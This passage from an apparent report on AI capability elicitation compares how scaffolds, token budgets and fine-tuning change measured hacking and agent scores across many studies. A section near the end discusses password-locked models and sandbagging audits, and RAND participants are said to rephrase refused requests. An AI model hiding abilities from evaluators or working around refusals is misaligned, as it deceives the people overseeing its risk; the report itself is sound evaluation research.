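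Palisade's runs with GPT-4o alone, on the same 85 tasks, give a cleaner comparison. In the original scaffold, which allowed ten actions, GPT-4o solved 26 tasks in one attempt and 43 in ten. In Palisade's best scaffold, with GPT-4o both planning and acting, it solved 79 in five attempts. Repetition accounts for 17 of the 53 additional tasks. The other 36 came from the better scaffold, even with half as many attempts.

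Some of the early failures had more to do with the scaffold than with hacking ability. The original scaffold showed the model only its last five actions and cut each output to 500 characters, so the model could no longer see some of what it had found. Agents also often found the flag but ran out of turns before they could submit it. Turtayev and colleagues kept the full history, allowed up to 30 turns and installed the software that the model had tried to use. Their biggest improvement came from having the model write down its reasoning before each command, a method known as ReAct. The original scaffold also misranked the models. In a single attempt, GPT-4 from June 2023 solved 40 of the 85 tasks, while the newer GPT-4o solved 26.

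To find out which parts of the scaffold mattered, Turtayev and colleagues changed one thing at a time in the version that had solved 81 tasks:

| Change to the best version | Tasks solved out of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o plans instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| No additional software | 78 |
| Commands stop after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
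| Original handling of the model's commands | 73 |
| GPT-4o mini acts instead of GPT-4o | 71 |

No single component explains the improvement. The small losses could be partly due to chance, because Turtayev and colleagues had seen agents solve a task once and fail it the next time under identical settings. Changing one part at a time can also understate that part's importance, since the remaining parts and the five attempts may make up for the loss. In the last line, the small model GPT-4o mini, with o1-preview planning for it, solved far more tasks than GPT-4o had in ten attempts with the original scaffold.

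A high score on an old public benchmark may also reflect memorization. Turtayev and colleagues grew suspicious when an agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, stuck on one exercise, sometimes submitted the flag from another. They told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, and it got nine right. It got seven of those within two turns, which suggested that those seven were easy. If all nine came from memory and the original scaffold had missed every one, GPT-4o's gain would still be 44 tasks. The check could not rule out subtler leaks, such as one task in which the agent used a web address from a different exercise. They concluded that the training data probably included part of the benchmark, but that the gains from better scaffolds were real.

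Palisade needed about five weeks to reach these scores, according to its later paper, *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025). That paper compares GPT-4o's 92% with an earlier 40% that it also attributes to GPT-4o, but the 40% was GPT-4's score, and GPT-4o started at 30%. An evaluator who had reported that 30% as GPT-4o's ability would have been wrong almost at once. Palisade tested only OpenAI models, so its results don't show how many tasks DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 would have solved in the better scaffold. They do undermine the broader inference that models of that generation had little hacking ability. Attackers can also automate part of this work. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, where they raised an open model's score on the benchmark by more than 40%, relative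 to its baseline, with eight hours of computation on one advanced chip.

### Open competitions and elicitation bounties

Palisade next tried to find out how much its own methods were missing. In March 2025 it worked with Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests, on a contest in which AI agents competed against people for prizes totalling $7,500. Its 20 challenges covered cryptography and working out what a compiled program does, and competitors could solve all of them on their own machines. Petrov and Volkov set the difficulty by running Palisade's InterCode-CTF scaffold on similar, older challenges and aiming for a success rate of about 50%.

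Four of the seven agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges. The best finished 20th among 403 registered teams, 158 of which solved at least one challenge. Palisade's own InterCode-CTF scaffold, which had held the record three months earlier, solved 14 and finished last of the seven agents. Claude Code, a widely available coding agent to which other Palisade staff had added only instructions for hacking contests, solved 19. So did one outside competitor's agent after 17 hours of work and a team's agent after about 500 hours. The contest shows that a forecast based on one group's best scaffold was too low within three months, but it doesn't measure how much the scaffolds contributed, since the agents also used different underlying models.

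A second contest a week later, Cyber Apocalypse, attracted 8,129 teams and offered 62 challenges. About two thirds of them required the agent to interact with another machine over a network, which Palisade had not designed its software to do. Its Claude Code agent solved only 5 challenges. The same agent had just solved 19 out of 20, so anyone who saw only the later score would have badly underestimated it.

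The top AI entry, an agent called CAI, finished 859th with 20 challenges solved. That rank understates its ability because, according to *CAI* (2025), its developers switched it off after three hours, when it was in 22nd place, while the human teams continued for days. By the end of the year they reported first places in several contests, and Veas Chavez, del Mundo de Torres and Turiel (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, declared that well-built agents had effectively solved the usual puzzle-style format. They have a product to promote, but many evaluators share their conclusion that contests need opponents who fight back.

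Petrov and Volkov propose making this kind of contest routine through elicitation bounties, in which a developer or government pays the outsiders who get the best performance from a model. The argument for bounties is that no single team can think of every method, and many teams working separately are less likely to share a blind spot. Bounties also cost less than an in-house team.

The first contest also exposed a weakness in the plan. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build AI for hacking, and none accepted. Petrov and Volkov suspect that such companies have other ways to prove their worth to customers. An unclaimed bounty is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the people best able to elicit it may not have tried. Bounties work best for tasks whose answers a computer can check. To catch an outdated result before release, the developer would have to give outsiders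 early access to the model. For a model already on the market, though, bounties are a practical way to keep its evaluation up to date.

### RAND's re-test of its own challenges

The research institute RAND has re-tested its own work and found a larger change in the result. The UK's AISI commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps less skilled people attack computer systems. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 157 participants to work on three complete attacks against practice systems, with or without AI. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and the models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

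On the easiest attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technically trained participants, but the effects on completing attacks were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Half of the participants with AI access had requests refused, and many of them had to rephrase their requests several times.

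RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running the newer models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the agent solved each challenge in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers gave the agent simple instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

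This re-test can't show how much of the change came from elicitation, because three things changed at once: the models were newer, they worked inside an agent scaffold instead of a chat window, and the agent did the work itself instead of advising a person. Separating the effect of the newer models from that of the scaffold would require running the 2025 models in Claude Code on the same challenges. There is some reason to think they would have done better there than as chatbots. Claude Code had already solved 19 of 20 contest challenges in March 2025, six months before RAND's trial began, so a suitable scaffold was available at the time. How well it would have handled RAND's attacks is unknown.

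Two details weaken the re-test a little. In at least one case, a model's task was easier because a different model had already made progress on the target system. RAND's own researchers operated the agent, so the claim that novices could do the same is inferred from how simple the instructions were.

RAND published the first study on 28 May 2026, and the second, on what AI could do as of April, followed four weeks later. A policymaker who read only the first would have learned that AI gave amateurs little help with serious attacks, even though a publicly available agent could already carry out the same attacks almost unaided. The trial had properly measured its participants' use of chatbots, but its result became outdated because people could now delegate the whole task to an agent.

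### Older and smaller models on findings credited to Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability and credited it with finding thousands of unknown flaws in important software. Several groups soon asked whether models that were already public could have found the same flaws with a better scaffold. If so, earlier evaluations had understated those models' abilities, and restricting the new one would give defenders less time.

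The boldest claims came from AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix software flaws and so has a commercial interest in the results. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Fort, gave eight small or inexpensive models the function that contained Mythos Preview's best-known discovery, a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. All eight found the flaw. But Fort had already isolated the right piece of code and explained its context, so the models didn't have to do the hardest part of the search. A reader then pointed out that one of the models also reported a flaw in the repaired version. When Fort tested six of the models on the repaired code, only one judged it safe every time.

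Fort then built a simple scanner that reads a program file by file. A model first makes notes on what a file does, then looks for flaws, and several more rounds try to remove false alarms. In Fort, *System Over Model*, six models examined the whole FreeBSD file three times before the repair and three times after. All six found the flaw at least once, and two found it every time. The small open model GPT-OSS-20B had wrongly reported a flaw in the repaired function in all three of its earlier tries. In the scanner it never made that mistake, and it still found the real flaw in two tries out of three. But another open model, Qwen3 32B, found the flaw less often in the scanner than when Fort had given it the function directly.

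An outside re-run found the task harder at a larger scale. In *System Over Model, Tested*, a security researcher writing as clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 files, using two open models running locally. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first. It turned up on a second run, but among so many false alarms that a person would have struggled to notice it, and clearbluejar had to change the scanner to make it useful.

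A more controlled experiment produced much weaker results. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) gave three models the files containing six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, without saying what was wrong. Each model had three attempts per flaw, with a limit of 20 turns and 15 minutes for each stage. GPT-5.5 found the right flaw in 5 of 18 attempts. A Claude model succeeded once. The paper calls this model Opus 4.7, but the identifier printed in the paper belongs to Opus 4, from May 2025. The open model Kimi K2 never succeeded. No model found the flaws in OpenBSD or Linux. When the models failed, they had usually settled early on a plausible suspicion elsewhere in the file.

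Kimi K2's results show how much depends on the help a model receives. It found the FreeBSD flaw when Fort gave it the isolated function, but failed all three times when David and Gervais gave it the complete files. Neither result shows the model's full ability, because a longer search with many more attempts might have succeeded. David and Gervais say that the public evidence does not yet separate Mythos Preview's ability from how Anthropic elicited it and how much searching Anthropic paid for.

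People who re-find a known flaw also have hindsight, since they know that it exists and roughly what kind it is. This applies to *Code-Augur* (2026), in which an agent using the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro took 2.25 hours and $1.39 to find another flaw first reported by Mythos. It also applies to *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, in which a security company used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in an open-source agent.

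Fort also found new faults, which are better evidence. The scanner used GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model in that range, to check about 35,000 FreeBSD files and flagged hundreds of possible faults. Fort reviewed the top 30 to 40 with the help of other AI tools and found several real ones, at least one of which a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. All the scans and tests together cost less than $100. The review contributed to this result, but a test of GPT-5.4-nano's hacking ability in a chat window would hardly have predicted it.

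To attack a system, a hacker must find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control of the system. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assesses these two steps separately. Earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and the surge in reported flaws after Mythos Preview's release may be due in large part to the money spent on searching, which included up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. But Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development.

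Fort's first set of tests supports the same conclusion. The small models could discuss how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but none arrived at the method Mythos Preview had used to make the attack work, and Fort did not test whether their alternatives would run. In these re-tests, better scaffolds brought older and smaller models closer to Mythos Preview at finding flaws, the precursor capability, but the results did not show that those models could also build the attack.

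## Controlled comparisons of scaffolds and fine-tuning

Most of the hacking re-tests began because someone suspected an earlier score was too low, so they are likely to be cases with a large elicitation gap. A typical score might rise much less. Researchers can estimate the typical rise more accurately by choosing tasks and models in advance and running each model with several elicitation methods.

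### METR's study of GPT-4

In 2024, METR tried to estimate how much safety margin evaluators should leave for later improvements in elicitation. It compiled 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, server repairs, science questions and rough numerical estimates. It then tested a series of agents, each consisting of a model and its scaffold, and allowed each agent 500,000 tokens per task.

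The first agents used the same simple scaffold with different versions of GPT-4. The success rate was 5% with the raw model, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, and 30% with the June 2023 version. METR then kept that version and improved the scaffold. It adopted OpenAI's format for calling tools and added tools for browsing and editing files. Finally, it had GPT-4 propose eight actions at each step and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions, pick the best. Together, these changes raised the success rate to 38%.

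The 30% and 38% figures each had an error range of six points either way, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. If the two errors were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points.

METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a model dramatically more capable once it has been competently fine-tuned to act as an agent. OpenAI's post-training had raised the success rate about as much as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did in METR's best scaffold. A likely explanation is that this training had already taught the model to follow a format, call tools and work in steps, which left the scaffold less to correct.

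METR still expected substantial room for improvement. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and it left out some obvious techniques, such as training the model on human demonstrations. The tasks were also a poor measure of dangerous capabilities. Two very easy hacking exercises made up 2% of the total score, and METR thought more improvement might be possible on tasks that OpenAI's training had not targeted. Two other choices probably exaggerated the gains. METR favoured tasks that its agents could sometimes do, which makes differences between agents look bigger, and it spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model.

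METR also tried two public scaffolds with the same model, and both did noticeably worse than its own simplest one. METR had therefore started from a reasonably good scaffold, which helps explain why Palisade gained so much more on InterCode-CTF, where it replaced a scaffold that hid most of the model's earlier work.

When METR later tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, it found that neither outperformed the best public model it had evaluated, but it could not confidently set an upper limit on their capabilities.

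### Commercial coding agents and METR's scaffolds

By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had put a great deal of work into their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and some readers doubted METR's results because METR used its own, simpler scaffolds. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. If the commercial agents were much better than METR's scaffolds, its published time horizons would be too short.

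METR (2026) compared two scaffolds for each of two models. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a simple ReAct scaffold, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, which has copies of the model give advice, propose several actions and rate them before carrying out the best. To see how far chance could explain the differences, METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, while Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%.

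METR suggests that the commercial agents do no better because their makers designed them for users who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, even though no user was present. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to a plan that had turned out badly.

METR looked for faults that might have lowered the commercial agents' scores. It found that the scoring program had rejected some correct answers over stray spaces or line breaks, and corrected those scores. It also gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, which barely changed the preliminary result. Its versions of the two agents still had minor flaws, and METR thought that small changes, such as a prompt telling the model not to give up early, could bring moderate gains. It had not tried GPT-5-Codex, which might suit Codex better, but doubted that using it would more than double the time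 horizon.

METR's comparison is good evidence against a huge hidden gain from switching between competent general-purpose scaffolds. Its earlier checks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had also shown no major improvement. But the comparison didn't include any scaffolds built for one narrow task, such as Naptime, which greatly improved results on Meta's exploitation tests.

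### Three scaffolds on GAIA

A much larger difference appeared on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that require a model to search the web, read files and reason in several steps. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) preregistered predictions, then ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. The scaffolds were ReAct; Planner-Actor-Rater, which divides the work between a planner, an actor that uses the tools and a rater that can send work back; and planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a complete plan before using any tools.

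The table shows the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. Level 2 questions are harder than Level 1. Some runs ended early because of technical faults, and the last two columns treat the main group of these runs differently.

| Model | Level 1, broken runs left out | Level 2, broken runs left out | Level 2, broken runs counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
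| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in Planner-Actor-Rater, which gives the headline difference of 28 points. That figure depends heavily on the runs that failed to finish. Starace planned 6,255 runs, and 5,907 finished. The main cause of the failures was an error code from Anthropic's service that the company's published software could not read. This mostly affected Opus and Sonnet in the two newer scaffolds on Level 2, where Opus finished only 82% of its Planner-Actor-Rater runs.

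Counting the broken runs as failures treats a software fault as the model's failure, so 14 points is probably too low. Leaving them out assumes they would have succeeded as often as the others. That may be too generous, because the fault arose while a model was fetching web pages, and questions that require a lot of fetching may be harder. The true difference for Opus probably lies between the two figures, and would still be larger than the gain from METR's improvements with GPT-4.

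The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had web search and a text editor. The comparison with ReAct still fairly measures how much a score can change, but it can't show whether planning or better tools caused the change.

The two newer scaffolds used the same tools, so comparing them isolates the effect of how they organise the work. On Level 2, Gemini scored 75% with Planner-Actor-Rater and 86% with planner-then-executor, and all its runs finished, although the error ranges overlapped. But for Haiku, the smallest model, planner-then-executor was the worst scaffold on Level 1, at 23%. An evaluator who chose a scaffold because it worked well for one model could therefore badly under-elicit another.

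Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the three Claude models, this was true on Level 1 when the broken runs were left out, but not on Level 2. The Level 1 result may partly reflect limited room to improve, since the best scores there were around 85%. Starace also switched off reasoning mode for every model to limit costs, and a model that plans at length on its own might gain less from a scaffold that makes it plan.

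In Level 2 runs where a tool returned an error, ReAct agents reached the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% for Planner-Actor-Rater and 51% for planner-then-executor. Ord suspected that poor recovery was behind failures on long tasks, but Starace did not establish what caused the difference between scaffolds.

### Whether stronger models depend less on scaffolds

Evaluation results would stay accurate for longer if scaffolds mattered less with each generation of models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects published SWE-bench scores that suggest this trend, as AISI's tests did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 34% and 54% depending on the scaffold, while the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73% and 78%. But different teams produced these scores, and the second range combines results from two models.

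*Harness-Bench* (2026) is a more controlled comparison of ten models in seven scaffolds (which it calls "harnesses") on 274 tasks. When a score of 0.8 was enough to pass a task, the better models' results varied less across scaffolds (a correlation of −0.73). This pattern disappeared when only full credit counted (+0.16). So the stronger models may get most of a task right in any scaffold but still need a good one to finish it. Full credit is the relevant measure for an attack that fails if any step fails.

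The kind of task also seems to matter. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) describes Hu and colleagues' comparison of ten models, in which better models gained less from a scaffold than weaker ones when repairing reported faults, but more on open-ended software work. That agrees with the GAIA results, where the differences among the Claude models shrank only on the easier questions.

Estimates of how much the scaffold affects scores vary widely. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold shifted Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points on SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench, while the six leading models differed by 4.9 points in a common scaffold. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites results from another benchmark where the choice of model mattered more. One model's scores varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds,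 while the scores of twelve models in one scaffold varied by 16.8. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* mentions a study by Zhao and colleagues in which one small coding model's score varied by up to 44 points across six scaffolds.

Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of models, since six leading models will score closer together than a dozen of mixed ability. Part of the rest comes from what the figures measure. Adding a bad scaffold to a comparison widens the distance between the best and worst scaffolds, but it doesn't widen the elicitation gap. A 44-point spread is therefore compatible with METR's finding of no clear difference if METR's scaffolds were already near the top.

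### An agent that improves itself

Better scaffolds usually take skilled people some time to write. Wei and colleagues, at Princeton University and elsewhere, studied how much an attacker could gain by having an open model improve its own hacking agent without help from a stronger model or an expert. In the five approaches they tried, the agent made more attempts, took more steps per attempt, rewrote its instructions after a failure, was fine-tuned on its successful attempts, or redesigned the procedure it followed.

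The agent initially solved 58% of 36 test exercises from InterCode-CTF. A relative gain of more than 40% raised that to above 81%, or about eight more exercises. The computing cost less than $36.

Part of this gain comes from comparing a single-attempt average with pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k is a fair measure for an attacker who works on a private copy of a program and can start again after each failure. It is less fair for attacks on a live network, where repeated failures may lock an account or alert the defenders. Wei and colleagues used only single-attempt scores for those attacks.

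More attempts and more steps also raised the agent's scores on two other collections of hacking exercises, from university and professional contests, although each addition helped less than the last. One change in elicitation therefore improved several precursor skills at once. But longer fine-tuning made the agent's attempts more alike, so repeating them was less useful, which shows that the gains from different elicitation methods don't always add up.

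### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

The developer of an open model has particular reason to look for the best elicitation method before release, because it can't add safeguards later. OpenAI did this for its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. They used OpenAI's best training methods and assumed a technically skilled attacker with at least a million dollars to spend on computing.

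The biology scores rose substantially on many tests. On one set of written questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill.

Fine-tuning hardly changed the model's hacking scores. It did slightly better on professional-level capture-the-flag exercises, but within the margin of error. On simulated networks, which are closer to a real attack, it and every other model tested scored 0% unless the researchers gave them hints. The researchers also tried other kinds of training and had the model choose among several possible actions at each step, but no method added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional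 set.

Wallace and colleagues trace most of the improvement in biology to ending refusals and giving the model a web browser. Neither helped much with hacking, because the original model had never refused the hacking tests and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most of the remaining failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon on promising approaches. The model had already been trained extensively in those general skills, so the researchers were not surprised that further training focused on hacking added little. METR had given a similar explanation for its small gain with GPT-4.

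The experiment counts against the idea that better elicitation raises all dangerous capabilities together, since the changes that helped most in biology did almost nothing for hacking. It is a weaker test of whether a precursor and the matching dangerous capability rise together. In hacking, the precursor barely improved, so little improvement in network attacks could be expected, and the 0% score on those attacks would have hidden a small one. In biology, several skills improved within one training run, but some of that improvement came from the model no longer withholding answers it could already give, and none of the tests measured whether a person could make a weapon with the model's help.

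According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach the High threshold in either field even after this fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they had used basic scaffolds and small training sets that contained no examples of unknown flaws in real software. Fort's later success at finding such flaws with the smaller gpt-oss-20b doesn't contradict OpenAI's conclusion about the threshold, but it involved a skill that capture-the-flag exercises had not covered.

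### Models with deliberately hidden abilities

Researchers normally cannot tell how much ability an elicitation method has missed. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained a model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They could then try to elicit the hidden ability without the password and measure how much they had recovered by comparing the model's score with its score when given the password.

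Greenblatt and colleagues tested programming, mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and multiple-choice questions. When they fine-tuned on good examples, one was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, while the multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Fine-tuning recovered less when the examples came from a weak model and were often wrong, however many there were. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of one of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude 3, which used examples written by an earlier Claude model to elicit dangerous abilities.

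They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and learns from those a grader marks correct. This often recovered most of the ability, but only if the model already got some answers right without the password. It did badly in mathematics when the imitated model was so weak that there were almost no correct solutions to learn from. Evaluators face the same difficulty when a model scores near zero on a dangerous task and nobody has good examples to train it on.

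Training a model to recover one hidden ability often restored others. When the researchers had hidden both programming and mathematics in the same model, training it on examples from one subject also restored its performance in the other. This usually worked even when each subject had its own password. It is the clearest experimental case of one change in elicitation raising separate abilities together. However, the researchers had created the common obstacle themselves by training the model to underperform, and in an ordinary model, two abilities might be held back for unrelated reasons.

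Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found more mixed results with larger models. Prompting was unreliable, but training on a single correct example of the task recovered full performance. When a model underperformed on many tasks, training usually also improved its performance on tasks it wasn't trained on. But when a model underperformed only on hacking exercises, training on other subjects did not improve its hacking score. Evaluators who fine-tune a model on harmless tasks therefore can't assume that this will also reveal its dangerous abilities.

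These hidden abilities may be easier to recover than natural ones. In a small-scale test, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. The password also reveals only what prompting could reach, and a model with new tools or further training might do better.

### How far these gains would carry a model

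A rise from 30% to 38% and a rise from 75% to 86% are hard to compare directly, but the simple model of precursor and dangerous tasks used earlier puts them on a common scale. In that model, a success rate of p means that ability exceeds the task's difficulty by ln(p / (1 − p)), so the gain from better elicitation is the change in this quantity.

| Comparison | Before | After | Gain in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
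| GPT-4, OpenAI's post-training | 5% | 30% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4, METR's improvements | 30% | 38% | 0.4 |
| Opus 4.7, GAIA Level 2, broken runs counted as failures | 56% | 70% | 0.6 |
| Opus 4.7, GAIA Level 2, broken runs left out | 56% | 84% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GAIA Level 2, same tools | 75% | 86% | 0.7 |
| Self-improving hacking agent, InterCode-CTF | 58% | 81% | 1.1 |

Suppose one of these gains carried over in full to a dangerous task on which the model succeeds 5% of the time. METR's improvements would raise its success rate to about 7%, and the largest scaffold effect on GAIA would raise it to about 18%. Either increase would matter to an attacker who can try many times, but the model would still fail on most attempts. Post-training on the scale of OpenAI's work on GPT-4 would raise the rate to 30%. These conversions are rough, and averages over tasks of mixed difficulty tend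 to understate the change in ability.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the gain carries over to dangerous tasks. To test this, researchers would have to run the old and new elicitation methods on a precursor task and a dangerous task with the same model. METR only hoped to learn something about dangerous tasks from its general ones, and GAIA includes no dangerous tasks.

One obstacle is that precursor and dangerous-capability tasks are designed to differ greatly in difficulty, and it is hard to detect a change in ability from a score near 0% or 100%. If scores are informative only between 10% and 90%, then in the simple model no agent can have informative scores on two tasks whose difficulties are more than 4.4 units apart. OpenAI ran into this problem with gpt-oss, which did well on school-level hacking exercises but failed on every simulated network when given no hints.

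Cost also limits controlled comparisons. Starace ran out of Anthropic credit partway through a study of fairly short questions. Attacks on a whole simulated network, like AISI's, can use far more tokens, and a comparison needs many attempts with each scaffold. In biology, evaluators can't safely run the dangerous task, so they compare one stand-in task with another. Developers also have good reason to keep the details of their strongest methods private, as OpenAI did with its fine-tuning of gpt-oss, which makes it hard for outsiders to repeat the experiment on a second model.

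## Measurements of the same models at different token budgets

The token budget is easier to study than a scaffold because researchers can change it without touching the model, the prompt or the tools. If they let a model use up to 50 million tokens and record how many it has used when it solves each task, they can calculate its score at any smaller limit, without rerunning the test, by counting successes beyond that limit as failures.

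### How extra tokens raise a score

A model can use extra tokens for one longer attempt or for more attempts. A longer attempt gives it room to explore and to find and fix mistakes, while a new attempt lets it start again on a different route. If a model solves an exercise 5% of the time with 2 million tokens, 25 independent attempts would use 50 million tokens and have a 72% chance of producing at least one success. But if another exercise takes the model at least 10 million tokens, it will fail every 2-million-token attempt and can only succeed with a longer one.

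The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, also limits long attempts. A model rereads its history at each step, and the rereading counts towards the budget, so a run with 100,000 tokens of history uses up 50 million tokens in about 500 steps. By then the history may no longer fit in the window. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used a tool that had the model replace its earlier steps with a summary whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens. The smallest context window among the models was 200,000 tokens.

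A larger budget therefore helps only if the scaffold lets the model use it. McFadyen and colleagues list reasons why a score can stop rising before the model reaches its own limit, including poor handling of the history, step limits and timeouts.

### The first results, with Irregular

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (AISI, March 2026) describes tests that AISI and Irregular each ran on their own private hacking tasks. Both organisations compared models released in November 2025 with earlier ones. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both let the models condense their history.

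Both older and newer models did better with larger token budgets, but the newer ones gained more and could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no model could do those tasks.

AISI could not say precisely how much of this came from the scaffold and how much from the models. But the models ran in the same type of scaffold, so the difference between the generations probably comes from the models. The samples were large enough to show the rise but too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

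Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, offers an explanation for the difference. Reasoning models learn by working through problems, using up to some maximum amount of computation on each. Early ones such as OpenAI's o1 seem to have gained nothing from exceeding that maximum. If training allowed up to 100,000 tokens per problem, a million would not have helped. Recent models keep improving well past the maximum, at least in some fields, and Tillman expects teams of cooperating agents and better handling of long histories to extend the gains further. Outsiders can't easily check this explanation, because they don't know how much computation a model used per problem in training.

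### Time horizons at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens

AISI normally measures time horizons for hacking with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. It keeps the cap low so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the low cap understates what the strongest models can do.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, found that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened one recent model's time horizon, measured at an 80% success rate, from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the strongest models at the time, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

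The 14-hour figure is the less reliable of the two. When AISI published its earlier estimates, the longest task in the set took a person 12 hours, only six tasks took eight hours or more, and the institute had timed few people on those six. It also found that without the 2.5-million cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. The later estimate must therefore depend heavily on the shape of the curve AISI fitted to the results. The rise from 40 minutes to 4 hours is well within the range of task lengths, and it is still a sixfold gain from the budget alone.

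Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so the budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Using the smaller budget, AISI had estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months. That estimate covers a longer period, but if its trend were steeper by the same amount at the larger budget, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months. A developer who left a safety buffer of two doublings would then have about six months instead of more than nine.

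### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

To see how many tokens a task requires, AISI took the successful run by any model that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 hacking exercises and 211 of METR's software tasks. This minimum grows with the time a skilled person needs for the task, following a power law with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1, so a task ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. Individual tasks vary a great deal around this trend.

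AISI estimates that The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over, takes a person about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If the tokens needed were strictly proportional to human time, a task would need 1.5 million tokens for each hour it takes a person. A cap of 2.5 million tokens would then prevent a model from finishing any task that takes a person longer than an hour and 40 minutes, while a half-hour task would need less than a third of the cap.

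A small token cap can therefore hide a dangerous capability while still revealing its precursor. AISI reports that Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest hacking exercises on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. Based on the average trend, tasks of this length, eight hours or more, would have needed a far larger budget. Yet no model, including Mythos Preview, could finish the network attack on less than 30 million tokens. A developer who tested with the smaller budget would have received a clear warning from the exercises but seen the model fail the network attack, and might have concluded that there was still time to prepare. Raising the budget would then have improved the network result but not the exercise scores, which were already at their maximum.

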